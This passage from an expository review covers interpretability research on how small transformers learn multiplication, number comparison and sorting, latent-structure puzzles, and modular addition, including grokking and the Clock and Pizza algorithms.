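The attention patterns suggest how that model collects its partial products. To predict c₂, it needs a₂ × b₀, a₁ × b₁, a₀ × b₂ and the carry from the lower columns. In the first layer, each attention head (one of several attention units working in parallel) attends to only two digits, one from each number. At the position of b₂, for example, one head attends to a₁ and b₁ and another to a₀ and b₂. The model stores the result at that position before it has written any of the answer. When the model reaches c₂, heads in the second layer attend to the positions that store the pairs it needs. Bai and colleagues call this an attention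 tree because the connections branch from the answer digit to pairs of input digits.

A head that attends to two digits outputs a weighted average of the two digits' vectors, and this average can still identify the pair. With equal weights, 3 × 4 and 4 × 3 would look the same, which would not matter because their products are equal. The model also represents single digits with periodic waves, as models trained on modular addition do.

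The evidence for the tree is weaker than the evidence from swapping digits. It comes from attention patterns averaged over 1,000 held-out problems, and Bai and colleagues report no patching experiment testing whether the answers depend on the stored products. They are also unsure how the model obtains a₀ × b₀.

### A second loss that repairs training

If the failing model lacked the column totals, teaching it to calculate them should help. Bai and colleagues went back to training on questions and answers alone, but added a second loss. They attached a linear predictor to each of two attention heads in the second layer and trained it to output the column total at every answer position. The full loss was

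L = L₀ + λ × the average of (z − t)²

where L₀ is the ordinary loss on the text, z is a predictor's output, t is the true column total and λ sets the weight of the new term. The average runs over both heads and all eight answer digits. In 8331 × 5015, the total for c₃ is 49, so the answer digit is 9 and the carry is 4.

With this auxiliary loss, the two-layer model reached 99% accuracy. It again learned c₀, c₁ and c₇ first, then c₂, c₃, c₄ and c₆, and finally c₅. It developed a similar attention tree and a head that attends to all the necessary digits at once.

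Bai and colleagues take this as confirming that ordinary training fails to find long-range dependencies, and they acknowledge that the auxiliary loss works only for this task. But the loss also gives the model a much easier target. As with the column totals in the addition scratchpads, each input digit on its own helps predict the total, 49, but is almost no help in predicting the answer digit, 9. The loss may have worked because it connected distant digits, or because it gave the model this easier target.

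### Digits a model can guess

The idea that models learn the predictable digits first appeared earlier, in work on the language models of 2023. Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Faith and Fate*, tested GPT-4 when it still got only 59% of three-digit multiplications right. They noticed that wrong answers were often partly right, and used a measure called relative information gain to predict which parts. For an answer digit Y and a set of input digits X, it is

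(H(Y) − H(Y|X)) / H(Y)

H(Y) is the entropy of Y, or the uncertainty about Y in bits, and H(Y|X) is the uncertainty that remains once X is known. The result is the mutual information as a fraction of its maximum possible value. It is 0 if X gives no information about Y and 1 if X determines Y.

For four-digit numbers, the two leading digits give 0.793 for the leading digit of the answer, and the two units digits give exactly 1 for its units digit. Even one units digit gives 0.223 because, for example, any multiple of a number ending in 5 ends in 0 or 5. A single units digit gives no such information in addition problems, which may be why the units digit is learned early here but was learned last in the addition models of Zhao and colleagues.

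The next table compares these values with the learning order that Bai and colleagues observed two years later. The third column gives the highest value for any two input digits. Dziri and colleagues list only values above 0.01.

| Answer digit | Partial products that can affect it | Highest gain from two input digits | Ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| c₀ (units) | 1 | 1.000 | learned early |
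| c₁ | 3 | 0.101 | learned early |
| c₂ | 6 | none listed | learned later |
| c₃ | 10 | none listed | never learned |
| c₄ | 13 | none listed | never learned |
| c₅ | 15 | none listed | never learned |
| c₆ | 16 | 0.088 | never learned |
| c₇ (leading) | 16 | 0.793 | learned early |

The measure works well for the two end digits and for c₃, c₄ and c₅. It does not explain why the model learned c₁ but not c₆, even though its values for them are so close. One difference is that c₁ depends on only four input digits. These have about 10,000 combinations, so each would appear about eight times in 80,800 evenly drawn examples, and the model could learn c₁ as a lookup table. c₂ has up to a million combinations, so the model must have learned it some other way.

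GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4 tended to get the predicted digits right, along with other surface features such as the number of trailing zeros, even when they wrote out their working.

### Have correct answers been pieced together from training?

Dziri and colleagues also asked whether correct answers come from a general method or from steps the model has already seen. They drew each calculation as a graph, with a node for every intermediate value and an arrow from each value to the ones that use it. In 7 × 49, one node is the product 7 × 9 = 63, and later nodes use its last digit and its carry. For each node, they counted how often the whole calculation leading to it occurred in the data they used to fine-tune GPT-3.

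These partial calculations appeared considerably more often for problems the model answered correctly than for problems it got wrong. Dziri and colleagues call the suspected method linearized subgraph matching, in which the model reproduces familiar pieces of calculations. They acknowledge that their evidence is a correlation. Problems with many zeros, for instance, contain common steps but are also easy to solve by any method. A stronger test would remove particular steps from the training data and check whether the model then fails on problems that use them.

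Dziri and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 to show its steps, then tested it on four-digit by two-digit problems, a size missing from the fine-tuning data. When its final answer was right, the written steps contained at least one error 82.3% of the time, so the steps did not fully determine those answers. Dziri and colleagues suggest that many of the products may have appeared, without the steps, in GPT-3's original training text.

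Fine-tuning on about 1.8 million multiplication problems without intermediate steps gave nearly perfect accuracy on problem sizes seen in training and much lower accuracy on larger ones. Dziri and colleagues kept training for 60 passes through the data, long after accuracy on the familiar sizes had levelled off, but accuracy on the larger sizes did not improve.

"Faith and Fate" also argues mathematically that long calculations are bound to go wrong. If each step fails independently with probability ε, all n steps are right with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is 1%, this is 85% for 16 steps and 37% for 100. The argument assumes that ε stays the same however many steps there are. It does not rule out training that makes ε almost zero, which the two-layer model that scored 100% on four-digit numbers shows is possible at a fixed length.

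It is also unclear how much data a model needs. Dziri and colleagues trained GPT-2 XL from scratch on 90 million multiplications of up to four digits, with one token per digit, and it still failed on three-digit problems. Yang and colleagues' far smaller model, with ten million parameters, got 77.8% of three-digit products right. The two papers differ in too many ways to identify the cause of this gap.

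### Multiplying by a single digit

Zhao and colleagues studied the simpler task of multiplying a number of up to 40 digits by a single digit. Each column contains one partial product and a carry of at most 8.

The model learned the product's digits from both ends. It learned the units digit quickly, and it also learned from the leading digit downward. The pattern was the same for plain and reversed answers, for two scrambled output orders, and for numbers of up to 50 digits. The mutual information between the input digits and the model's predictions also approached its value in the data earlier near the two ends of the product than in the middle.

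Variation in length may explain some of the progress on the highest digits. Zhao and colleagues chose every length from 1 to 40 equally often, so only one problem in 40 used the full length. If they padded short answers with zeros, as they did for addition, the highest digits were nearly always zero, and the model could learn to predict them from how long the answer should be.

The task still helps us judge the claim about long-range dependency. In the plain format, an answer digit can be more than 40 tokens away from the input digit directly above it, and the models learned to connect the two. Distance alone is therefore unlikely to explain why the four-digit models fail. A more plausible obstacle is the number of partial products they must combine to predict a middle digit.

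### Is the difficulty in the layout?

In *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, Wei (2026) rejects the usual diagnosis more completely. Each step of long multiplication on paper involves only neighbouring digits. Wei argues that the long-range dependency comes from writing the two numbers as a line of tokens and using a model with a fixed number of layers. It disappears with a different layout and a different kind of model.

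Wei's layout is a grid of binary digits in which the cell in row i and column j starts with the partial product aᵢ × bⱼ. At every step, values outside the first column move one cell down and one to the left. In the first column, any cell that holds 2 or more keeps the remainder after division by 2 and passes the carry down.

For example, 3 × 3 is 11 × 11 in binary, and all four partial products are 1. With the units digit at the top, the first column starts as 1, 1, 0, 0. Adding the second column, shifted down one place, gives 1, 2, 1, 0. Carrying gives 1, 0, 2, 0 and then 1, 0, 0, 1, which is 1 + 8 = 9.

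Wei trained a neural cellular automaton, a small network that updates every cell from its immediate neighbours, to carry out one such step. It has 321 parameters and was trained only on numbers of 2 to 6 bits. Applied repeatedly, it got every test product right at lengths up to 4,096 bits, although Wei tested only 50 random pairs at each of the larger sizes. All ten training runs succeeded.

This proves that multiplication has a simple local rule and that gradient descent can find it. But the setup makes the automaton's task much easier. The grid already contains all the partial products, the training data includes the correct next state for each intermediate state, and the network can take about as many steps as the numbers have bits. Wei did not test decimal numbers, whose partial products range from 0 to 81 instead of being 0 or 1.

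Wei trained three small transformers, with 6,625 parameters each, on the same grid layout and in the same way. All three learned to predict a single step perfectly, but their accuracy fell to 0% when they had to repeat the step on numbers longer than those in training. Wei attributes this to attention spreading over the whole grid, so that the weights a transformer learns on a small grid no longer suit a large one. On this view, changing the layout is not enough, because the architecture also has to match it.

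These transformers failed on longer numbers, whereas the model of Bai and colleagues failed on numbers of the length it had trained on. Transformers can still learn to multiply numbers of a fixed length when the digits are written as a line of tokens. *Dissecting Multiplication in Transformers* (2024), an earlier study cited by Wei, raised accuracy on five-digit multiplication from 0% to 99.9% by combining changes to training and architecture of the kind Wei calls patches, such as writing the answers in reverse, using deeper models and starting with easier problems.

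The two successful models of Bai and colleagues received the numbers as a line of tokens, as the failing model did, so the layout cannot explain why only the successful models learned the middle digits. Their attention trees serve some of the same function as Wei's grid, since the first layer gathers pairs of digits at separate positions and the second collects the pairs that belong to the same column.

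## Comparison and sorting: skills learned at the same time interfere

Every digit can affect the sum or product of two numbers, but a comparison of two four-digit numbers depends only on the first place where their digits differ. The rule is a hierarchy in which each pair of digits matters only if all the pairs to its left match. The numbers are equal if all four pairs match. When sorting numbers of different lengths, length comes first in the hierarchy, since 987 comes before 1234 even though 9 is more than 1.

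A model that can compare the digits in every place still has to learn which comparison takes precedence. Zhao and colleagues trained models on number comparison and sorting, and found that the models learn several of these digit comparisons at about the same time and that one can temporarily interfere with another.

### Learning "equal" disrupts an earlier skill

For the comparison task, Zhao and colleagues used 45,000 pairs, balanced by the number of leading digits they shared. On new pairs drawn the same way, accuracy rose at about the same time for all five groups, from pairs with no guaranteed match to identical pairs.

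Contrast pairs, which differ in a single digit, revealed a temporary setback that this test had missed. During the first 200 training steps, the model became good at pairs such as 9157 and 1157, which differ only in the thousands digit. Between steps 200 and 500, its errors on these pairs rose again while it was learning to answer "equal" when digits match. After that, it learned to handle both. Two more runs with other random seeds had similar setbacks. Zhao and colleagues interpret this as competition, in which the three matching digits favour "equal" and for a while outweigh the one that differs.

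The training data offer a further reason why the thousands digit suffered most. These are the numbers of pairs one would expect among the 45,000, calculated from the sampling method:

| Where the two numbers differ | Expected pairs |
|---|---|
| Thousands digit only | 8 |
| Hundreds digit only | 90 |
| Tens digit only | 900 |
| Units digit only | 9,000 |
| Nowhere (equal) | 10,000 |

Among training pairs whose last three digits match, "equal" is the right answer for 10,000 of 10,008. A model that used this shortcut and ignored the thousands digit would fail on every contrast pair for that digit, but its error on an ordinary test would rise by less than 0.02 percentage points. Balancing by shared leading digits makes close numbers common, but pairs that differ only in the thousands digit remain very rare.

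The setback may therefore be due as much to a shortage of examples as to interference between skills. Training on more pairs that differ only in the thousands digit would help separate the two explanations. The model recovered despite the shortage. By step 500, it had trained on each of those eight or so pairs only about six times.

### Sorting: perfect accuracy with missing skills

In the sorting task, the model receives four numbers and writes them in ascending order. When Zhao and colleagues drew the numbers uniformly from 0 to 9999, the model soon sorted such examples perfectly. But it got fewer than 10% right when the four numbers had one, two, three and four digits, as in 15, 4, 5303, 920. When all four numbers shared their first three digits, it put the last digits in the right order only about 70% of the time.

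Such inputs are too rare to affect the ordinary score. By calculation, about 2 in 100,000 uniform examples contain one number of each length, and about 1 in 185 contains at least one pair of four-digit numbers with the same first three digits.

For their main experiment, Zhao and colleagues therefore balanced the data in two ways. Each number was equally likely to have three or four digits, and the four numbers shared their first 0, 1 or 2 digits equally often. A separate test for each skill showed that the model first learned length in a crude sense, putting the commas in the right places before it could predict any digits. It then learned to order the digits in all four places mostly in parallel, with the fourth lagging behind. On the addition task, by contrast, the model had learned the digits one after another.

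Early in training, the model often applied these skills in the wrong order of precedence. Given 2774, 524, 996, 875, it should begin with 524, the smallest number. At step 150 it began with a 2 in 78% of such cases, as if the small first digit of 2774 mattered more than its length. The error rate peaked at 54% when the first digits were all the same and the second digit was misleading, and at 39% when the third digit was misleading. All three rates later fell.

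Zhao and colleagues also trained a model on four-digit numbers alone, so that it never had to compare lengths. It took 130 steps to order the first digits correctly more than 80% of the time, while the model trained on mixed lengths took 310. They count this as evidence that learning one skill slows the learning of another. But only 1 example in 16 in the mixed data contains only four-digit numbers, as the test does. The slower model therefore had far less practice on such examples, which could explain the delay without any interference.

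### Numbers spliced together

Other errors lasted until the end of training. The model sometimes wrote numbers that were not in the input, by joining the beginning of one input number to the end of another. Zhao and colleagues call these mixing errors and describe two common types. Their definitions give the following results for the input 1000, 6589, 6682, 9999, which is already in the right order:

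| Output | Numbers in the middle | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 6589, 6682 | Both numbers are intact |
| Swapping error | 6582, 6689 | The numbers exchanged their last digits |
| Repeating error | 6582, 6682 | The 2 appears twice and the 9 is lost |

In the swapping error, every column is in ascending order, with 5 before 6 in the hundreds place and 2 before 9 in the units place. A model that sorted each column separately would make this mistake. To test whether conflicts between columns matter, Zhao and colleagues compared two groups of test inputs in which the two middle numbers share their thousands and tens digits. In the conflicting group, the number with the larger hundreds digit has the smaller units digit, as in 6589 and 6682. In the agreeing group, the same number has the larger digit in both places, as in 6582 and 6689.

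The model made mixing errors on 6.63% of the conflicting inputs and 3.61% of the agreeing ones, so conflict made these errors about 1.8 times as common. The standard deviations across the last ten training checkpoints, 0.46 and 0.58 percentage points, are small compared with the difference between the two rates. They do not show how much the result would vary between separately trained models.

The model's final error on ordinary test examples was 1.7%, counting errors of every kind, whereas the other two figures count only mixing errors. Even the agreeing inputs are therefore clearly harder than average, but we cannot tell from the 1.7% how much more often the model mixes numbers on them. Sorting each column separately would give the right answer on every agreeing input, so the 3.61% must have some other cause.

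A follow-up test points to one. Zhao and colleagues kept the conflict between the hundreds and units digits but changed which other digits the two middle numbers shared.

| Middle numbers | Same thousands digit? | Same tens digit? | Mixing errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6589, 6682 | yes | yes | 6.63% |
| 6589, 7682 | no | yes | 3.61% |
| 6589, 6672 | yes | no | 0.0% |
| 6589, 5672 | no | no | 0.0% |

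When the tens digits differed, the mixing errors disappeared even though the conflict remained. The model may be losing track of which number it is copying. If it finds the next digit partly by locating the digit it has just written, then when both numbers have an 8 in the tens place, there are two possible next digits, 9 and 2. A conflict with the hundreds digits could then make it choose the wrong one. No experiment on the model's internals has tested this explanation, but it fits the results better than competition alone does.

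Repeating errors were common early in training and gradually disappeared, while swapping errors settled at about 6% in the conflicting group. Zhao and colleagues think these errors resemble the omitted and repeated terms in language models' answers to word problems.

### Sorting without digits

Close numbers can also be a hidden weakness in models that process each number as a single token instead of as digits. In *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer transformers of this kind to sort 16 different integers. The runs differed only in their random starting parameters. All the models sorted perfectly, but when the researchers removed the second layer's attention, some still did and others got almost nothing right.

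The models that did not need this attention could not sort 16 consecutive integers, while the models that used attention in both layers sorted them correctly. The chance of drawing such a set at random from 1 to 256 is less than one in 10²², so no ordinary test would reveal the failure.

Gatmiry and colleagues found that in these better models, the first layer tends to deal mainly with numbers whose successor is close, and the second with larger gaps. In most of these models, removing the second layer's attention did no harm where the next number was exactly one higher. So two mechanisms in the same model can complement each other instead of competing.

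The solution a model learned depended on small details of its starting parameters. In one set of 100 runs, 26% of the models used both layers. When the researchers raised the scale of the second layer's starting parameters from 0.010 to 0.013, all the models used both layers.

### Splitting accuracy into stages

In *Understanding the Staged Dynamics of Transformers in Learning Latent Structure*, Saha, Aminmansour and Fyshe (2025) found a more orderly progression and a way to measure it. They trained a transformer with about two million parameters on puzzles from a benchmark called Alchemy. Each puzzle has eight stones at the corners of an imaginary cube, and each potion turns a stone into the one at a neighboring corner. The model sees examples of these changes and must predict the result of a new one. The eight stones are drawn from a set of 108, and both the stones and the potions' effects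 vary from puzzle to puzzle.

In one version, the examples leave out a pair of potions with opposite effects. This removes all the edges in one direction and cuts the cube into two halves of four stones. The model must predict what one of the missing potions does, so the right answer always lies in the half opposite the starting stone. Saha and colleagues define three events:

- A: the predicted stone is one of the eight in the puzzle.
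- B: it is in the correct half.
- C: it is exactly right.

C can happen only if B does, and B only if A does. The overall accuracy is therefore a product:

P(C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

The table applies this formula to five hypothetical models.

| What the model does | P(A) | P(B given A) | P(C given A and B) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses among all 108 stones | 8/108 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0.9% |
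| Guesses among the eight in the puzzle | 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 12.5% |
| Guesses among the four in the correct half | 1 | 1 | 1/4 | 25% |
| Guesses among the three neighbours of the starting stone | 1 | 1/3 | 1 | 33.3% |
| Uses the true rule | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% |

A model that guesses among the three neighbours scores higher than one that guesses within the correct half, but it chooses the correct half less often, because the answer is the only one of the three neighbours in that half.

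The trained model went through a phase much like this. Over roughly the first 100 passes through the data, it learned to choose one of the eight stones. It then became good at finding the exact stone within the correct half, while its accuracy at choosing the half dipped below 50%. It finally learned to choose the correct half by about pass 320.

Saha and colleagues trace this order to the stones' reward feature, which follows the same pattern in every puzzle. For example, all the neighbours of the stone with reward +15 have reward +1, so the model can pick out likely neighbours without working out the whole cube. When they hid the starting stone's reward at test time, the dip disappeared and accuracy at choosing the half stayed higher than accuracy within it.

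As with the thousands digit, one subskill got worse while the model improved overall. Saha and colleagues describe learning as coarse-to-fine, with the model narrowing down the possible answers before it finds the right one. The sorting model partly fits this description. It learned where the commas go before it learned any digits, but it then learned the digit places together, even though the sorting rule ranks them.

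Some of the difference comes from how the two studies measure skills. Zhao and colleagues score each sorting skill on its own set of inputs, so the scores do not multiply to give the overall accuracy. The scores for the Alchemy puzzles do multiply to give it, but part of the coarse-to-fine order follows from the definitions, because a model cannot choose the right stone more often than it chooses one of the eight stones.

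### Composing steps and taking them apart

Saha and colleagues also compared two ways of using the examples. In composition, the model is given the effect of each individual potion and must predict the result of two to five potions in a row. In decomposition, it is given only the results of such sequences and must infer the effect of a single potion.

The model learned each stage of composition at about the same time for every sequence length, but longer sequences delayed learning in decomposition. There the model spent longer at 12.5% accuracy, where it could choose one of the eight stones but did no better than chance among them. The five-potion version took longest.

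Some of this asymmetry may come from the design of the puzzles. The composition inputs are all about 270 tokens long, while the decomposition inputs grow from 581 tokens for two potions to 3,605 for five. Longer composition problems are also easier than their length suggests. Each potion moves a stone in a fixed direction along one of the cube's three axes. The stone's final position therefore depends only on the last potion used on each axis, which means at most three potions matter even in a sequence of five.

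The learning curves also come from the fastest run for each of three random seeds. Across all the training settings that Saha and colleagues tried, the share of runs that completed the final stage looks different:

| Potions in a sequence | Composition | Decomposition |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 30% | 100% |
| 3 | about 48% | about 44% |
| 4 | about 70% | about 30% |
| 5 | about 30% | about 13% |

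Decomposition became less reliable as the sequences grew longer, which agrees with the learning curves. But with only two potions, it succeeded in every run, while composition failed in most. The experiments therefore support a claim about how difficulty grows with length in these puzzles, but not a general rule that combining steps is easier for transformers than separating them.

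## Modular addition: one accuracy score, several algorithms

Addition modulo p keeps only the remainder after division by p. A clock works modulo 12, so three hours after 10 o'clock it is 1 o'clock. In the experiments below, each number from 0 to p − 1 is a single token, so the model has no digits to align and no carries to work out. It starts with no information about how the numbers are related and has to learn this from examples. The whole task is a table of p × p entries, small enough to test every one. A network that gets them all right hasn't learned a shortcut, but it could be using any of several algorithms.

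### Accuracy that jumps late

In *Grokking* (2022), Power, Burda and colleagues trained transformers with about 400,000 parameters to fill in tables of this kind. Their best-known curve comes from division modulo 97, with half of the table as training data. Accuracy on the training half was close to perfect within 1,000 steps. Accuracy on the other half barely improved until step 100,000 and took nearly a million steps to become close to perfect. They named this late improvement grokking. At step 50,000, the network had only memorised its examples, but it could still learn the rule with more training.

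The delay depends heavily on the amount of training data. With larger training sets, the two accuracies rise together. On a table of permutations of five objects, with about 25 to 30% of the entries in training, each 1% less data lengthened the median time to generalise by 40 to 50%. The networks never generalised on some rules. For x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, they only memorised the training entries, even with 95% of the table. Weight decay, which shrinks all the parameters slightly at every step, more than halved the data needed to generalise compared with most other changes to training.

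Grokking also occurs outside transformers, and even outside neural networks. *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (Miller, O'Neill and Bui, 2023) reports it in linear regression, and *Omnigrok* (2022) reports a weaker form on ordinary data such as images of handwritten digits.

### Adding numbers as angles

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues worked out what one of these networks computes. They trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 pairs of numbers modulo 113. It soon memorised the training pairs, but its test accuracy rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through them.

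The algorithm they found treats numbers as angles. Here it is for 5 + 4 modulo 7, where the answer is 2:

1. The embedding places each number a on a circle, at the point (cos wa, sin wa), where w = 2πk/p. The whole number k is called the frequency. With k = 1, neighbouring numbers are 51.4° apart, so 5 is at 257.1° and 4 is at 205.7°.
2. The attention and MLP layers add the two angles by means of the identities cos w(a+b) = cos wa · cos wb − sin wa · sin wb and sin w(a+b) = sin wa · cos wb + cos wa · sin wb. For 5 and 4 these give the point (−0.22, 0.97), at 102.9°, which is where 2 lies.
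3. The output layer gives each candidate answer c the score cos w(a+b−c), which is 1 for the right answer and lower for the others.
4. It adds up the scores from several frequencies.

The last step matters because one frequency leaves the right answer only slightly ahead. Modulo 113, the runner-up would score 0.998. Other frequencies arrange the numbers in a different order around the circle, so the right answer has different neighbours each time. For 5 + 4 modulo 7, the scores are:

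| Candidate answer | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.50 |
| 0 or 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.50 |
| 5 or 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.50 |

Nanda and colleagues' network relied on five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). A weighted sum of the five cosine scores accounted for 95% of the variance in its outputs. When the researchers removed the five frequencies, performance fell to chance. When they removed everything else, the loss fell by 70%, so the rest of the output was slightly hurting performance.

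The same method can handle multiplication. Modulo 7, every number except 0 is a power of 3, so multiplying two numbers means adding their exponents. For example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so 2 × 6 is 3⁵, which is 5. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) describes a transformer that learned modular multiplication this way.

### What changes while test accuracy is flat

A progress measure is a number, calculated from a model's internals, that changes gradually while a mechanism forms and before the model's behaviour changes. *Beyond Progress Measures* (2025) traces the idea to a 2022 paper on another artificial task, sparse parities. Nanda and colleagues defined two such measures from the algorithm they had found:

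- Restricted loss is the loss when only the five key frequencies remain in the output. It falls as the network learns to add angles.
- Excluded loss is the loss on the training examples when those five frequencies are missing. It stays low as long as the network relies on memorised answers, which are spread over many frequencies.

| Passes through the data | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Test loss |
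|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 (memorisation) | falls | high | high |
| 1,400 to 9,400 (circuit formation) | rises | starts to fall | flat |
| 9,400 to 14,000 (cleanup) | levels off | keeps falling | drops suddenly |

For 8,000 passes, the network was moving from memorised answers to a general method, while its ordinary training and test losses barely changed. The jump came only when weight decay removed the memorised solution. Later work describes this as a competition between two circuits, though *Where Grokking Happens* (2026) concludes that its small transformers re-encode an existing circuit rather than switching from one module to another.

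These measures could not have predicted the jump, because calculating them requires knowing which five frequencies the finished network will use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that researchers typically derive progress measures from the completed mechanism and apply them to earlier checkpoints. Nanda and colleagues also say they have no general way to predict when a jump will happen.

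Nanda and colleagues' networks never grokked without weight decay or some other form of regularisation. Power and colleagues, however, obtained their grokking curve for division without weight decay, possibly because they trained on small random batches. Such batches add noise to the updates, which they found helps a network generalise. Nanda and colleagues used the whole training set at every step, which removes this noise.

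### The Clock and the Pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) compared two one-layer transformers trained to add modulo 59. One was a standard transformer, and in the other, attention always gave every position the same weight. Both learned to add with perfect accuracy and placed the numbers on circles, but the researchers concluded that the two networks then used different methods. They called the standard network's method, described above, the Clock, and the other network's method the Pizza.

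The Clock has to multiply the coordinates of one number by those of the other. Zhong and colleagues argue that attention makes this possible because it multiplies the vectors it passes on by weights that depend on the input. With constant attention, a network can only add the two numbers' vectors before they reach the MLP.

The Pizza therefore starts from the midpoint between the two numbers' points. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre of the circle, so the network only has to work out which line the midpoint is on. It can do this with absolute values, which are easy for an MLP to compute. For instance, |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, which turns the angle of the midpoint into the angle of the sum. The two methods give a candidate answer c these scores:

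Clock: cos w(a+b−c)

Pizza: |cos(w(a−b)/2)| × cos w(a+b−c)

The extra factor is the distance of the midpoint from the centre. If the two numbers are on opposite sides of the circle, the midpoint is at the centre and its direction is lost. On a clock face, 1 + 7 and 2 + 8 have the same midpoint but different sums. A Pizza network can make up for this with other frequencies, since numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle may be close together on another. The formulas give the following scores for the correct answer:

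| Sum modulo 7 | Clock, k = 1 or 2 | Pizza, k = 1 | Pizza, k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 + 4 = 2 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.62 |
| 6 + 3 = 2 | 1 | 0.22 | 0.90 |

Accuracy could not distinguish the two networks, so Zhong and colleagues examined their scores and embeddings. They first measured how an answer's score responds to a small change in each number's vector. The Pizza algorithm uses only the sum of the two vectors, so changing either one should affect the score in the same way, while the Clock algorithm's multiplication makes the effects differ. The average similarity between the two responses was 99% in the constant-attention network and 33% in the standard one.

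They then checked whether the score of the correct answer depends on the difference a − b, as the Pizza formula predicts. Their measure, distance irrelevance, ranges from 0, when the difference alone determines the score, to 1, when it has no influence. It was 0.17 for the constant-attention network and 0.85 for the standard one.

In a third test they deleted parts of the embeddings. With only one circle left, the constant-attention network got 32.8% of sums right, and none when the two numbers differed by certain amounts. With three circles it got 91.4% right, whereas the standard network needed only three circles to get every sum right. Networks using the two methods can therefore be equally accurate when intact but fail differently when parts of their embeddings are deleted.

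Zhong and colleagues also trained networks with mixtures of constant and learned attention. Networks with more learned attention tended to use the Clock, and wider networks needed more learned attention before they switched to it. But only 34% of the one-layer transformers, and between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers, had embeddings close enough to perfect circles to count as circular. The cut-off was strict, so some of the rest may have been nearly circular. Others arranged the numbers along a line or a three-dimensional curve, and how those networks add is still unexplained.

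### One algorithm or two?

Two papers from 2025, by overlapping teams, dispute this division. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, by McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, argues that both methods are versions of a single strategy. It compares this strategy to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. Similarly, each frequency in a network narrows the answer to a group of candidates. For 5 + 4 modulo 7, the first frequency gives positive scores to 1, 2 and 3, the second to 2, 5 and 6, and the third to 0, 2 and 4. Only 2 is in all three groups.

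McCracken and colleagues prove that the number of frequencies needed for a clear answer grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and the networks they trained follow this pattern. Their account explains why networks of different designs use only a few circles, and it is consistent with the Clock and the Pizza being different ways of carrying out the same plan, as two programs can use the same algorithm with different code.

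Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and argue that the pure Clock does not occur in practice. They examined the inputs to the MLP's neurons in a Clock network and a Pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had trained. If attention had already added the angles, all pairs with the same sum would share one point on a circle. In both networks, the pairs instead filled a disc, which is the shape produced by adding the two vectors. They also trained hundreds of their own networks and found nearly the same pattern with constant and learned attention.

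Their own training runs used 90% of the pairs and very little weight decay, whereas Nanda and colleagues used 30% and far more weight decay. Those runs alone would be weak evidence that the Clock never occurs. The disc in Zhong and colleagues' own Clock network is stronger evidence, and it contradicts the idea that attention does the multiplication. It is still consistent with the differences that Zhong and colleagues measured in the final scores, and with Nanda and colleagues' finding that the MLP's output represents the angle of the sum. Two networks could pass the same disc to their MLPs and process it differently afterwards. Whether that counts as one algorithm or two depends on how detailed the description of an algorithm should be.

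The terminology is not settled either. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) still describes the network of Nanda and colleagues as a Clock. Researchers agree more about the circles, which *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) calls a robust regularity across studies of modular addition.

### Adding numbers through variables

In *Assign and Add*, Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026) asked whether a model that has learned modular addition can use it inside a larger task. Their model adds two numbers modulo 59, but either number may appear as a variable assigned earlier in the text, as in c = 1, f = 17, a = 42, f + 19 = 36. There are 12 variables, and random padding prevents the model from relying on fixed positions for the assignments. The model is a two-layer transformer with one attention head per layer and an MLP only in the second layer.

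Exoo and colleagues left two kinds of gap in the training data. They left out about 30% of the possible pairs of numbers in every form, so if 1 + 3 was missing, c + 3 with c = 1 was missing too. They also kept some variables out of the first or second place in the sum, so the model might train on 14 + b but never on b + 14. After training, the model got 99.4% of the sums with unseen pairs right, and 99.6% of those with variables in unseen places.

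This compositional test was easier than the one in which networks saw "jump" almost only by itself. Here the model practised every variable in some sums, and other variables appeared in both places. The model also needed enough data of each kind. In further runs of 30,000 steps, models generalised to all plain sums only if they trained on at least about 25% of the pairs. To handle sums of two variables, they had to see at least about one such sum for every five plain ones. These thresholds might be lower with longer training, since networks that grok can make up for missing data with more steps.

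The model learned plain addition first, in about 5,000 steps. Between steps 5,300 and 5,400 it learned to look up variables, and accuracy rose rapidly on every test except those with variables in unseen positions. Accuracy on those tests caught up only between steps 14,500 and 16,000. Until then, the model failed completely on sums of two variables when one particular variable was in a position where it had never appeared in training. For roughly 9,000 steps, an in-distribution test would have missed this failure. The model eventually learned to solve these sums without training on any of that kind.

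### One circuit for both forms

Exoo and colleagues traced how the finished model handles a sum such as f + 19, where f has been assigned the number 17. In the first layer, the 17 attends to the f in front of it and stores that label, while the final equals sign collects f and 19 from the sum. In the second layer, the equals sign attends to the number whose label matches f, and to 19 directly. It passes a combination of the two to the MLP, which adds them. The lookup is a variant of an induction head, a common circuit that finds an earlier occurrence of a token and copies what came after it.

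The main evidence for a shared circuit is that the vector entering the MLP was almost the same whether the model received 3 + 4 directly or through variables, while vectors for different sums were much less similar. All later processing depends only on this vector, so it must also be nearly the same in both cases. Exoo and colleagues then cut out the lookup and fed the MLP the combined vectors for all 3,481 pairs of numbers. It got 99.94% right, missing only about two pairs. The inputs to its neurons were sums of one wave for each number, the same pattern that McCracken and colleagues found in networks trained on addition alone.

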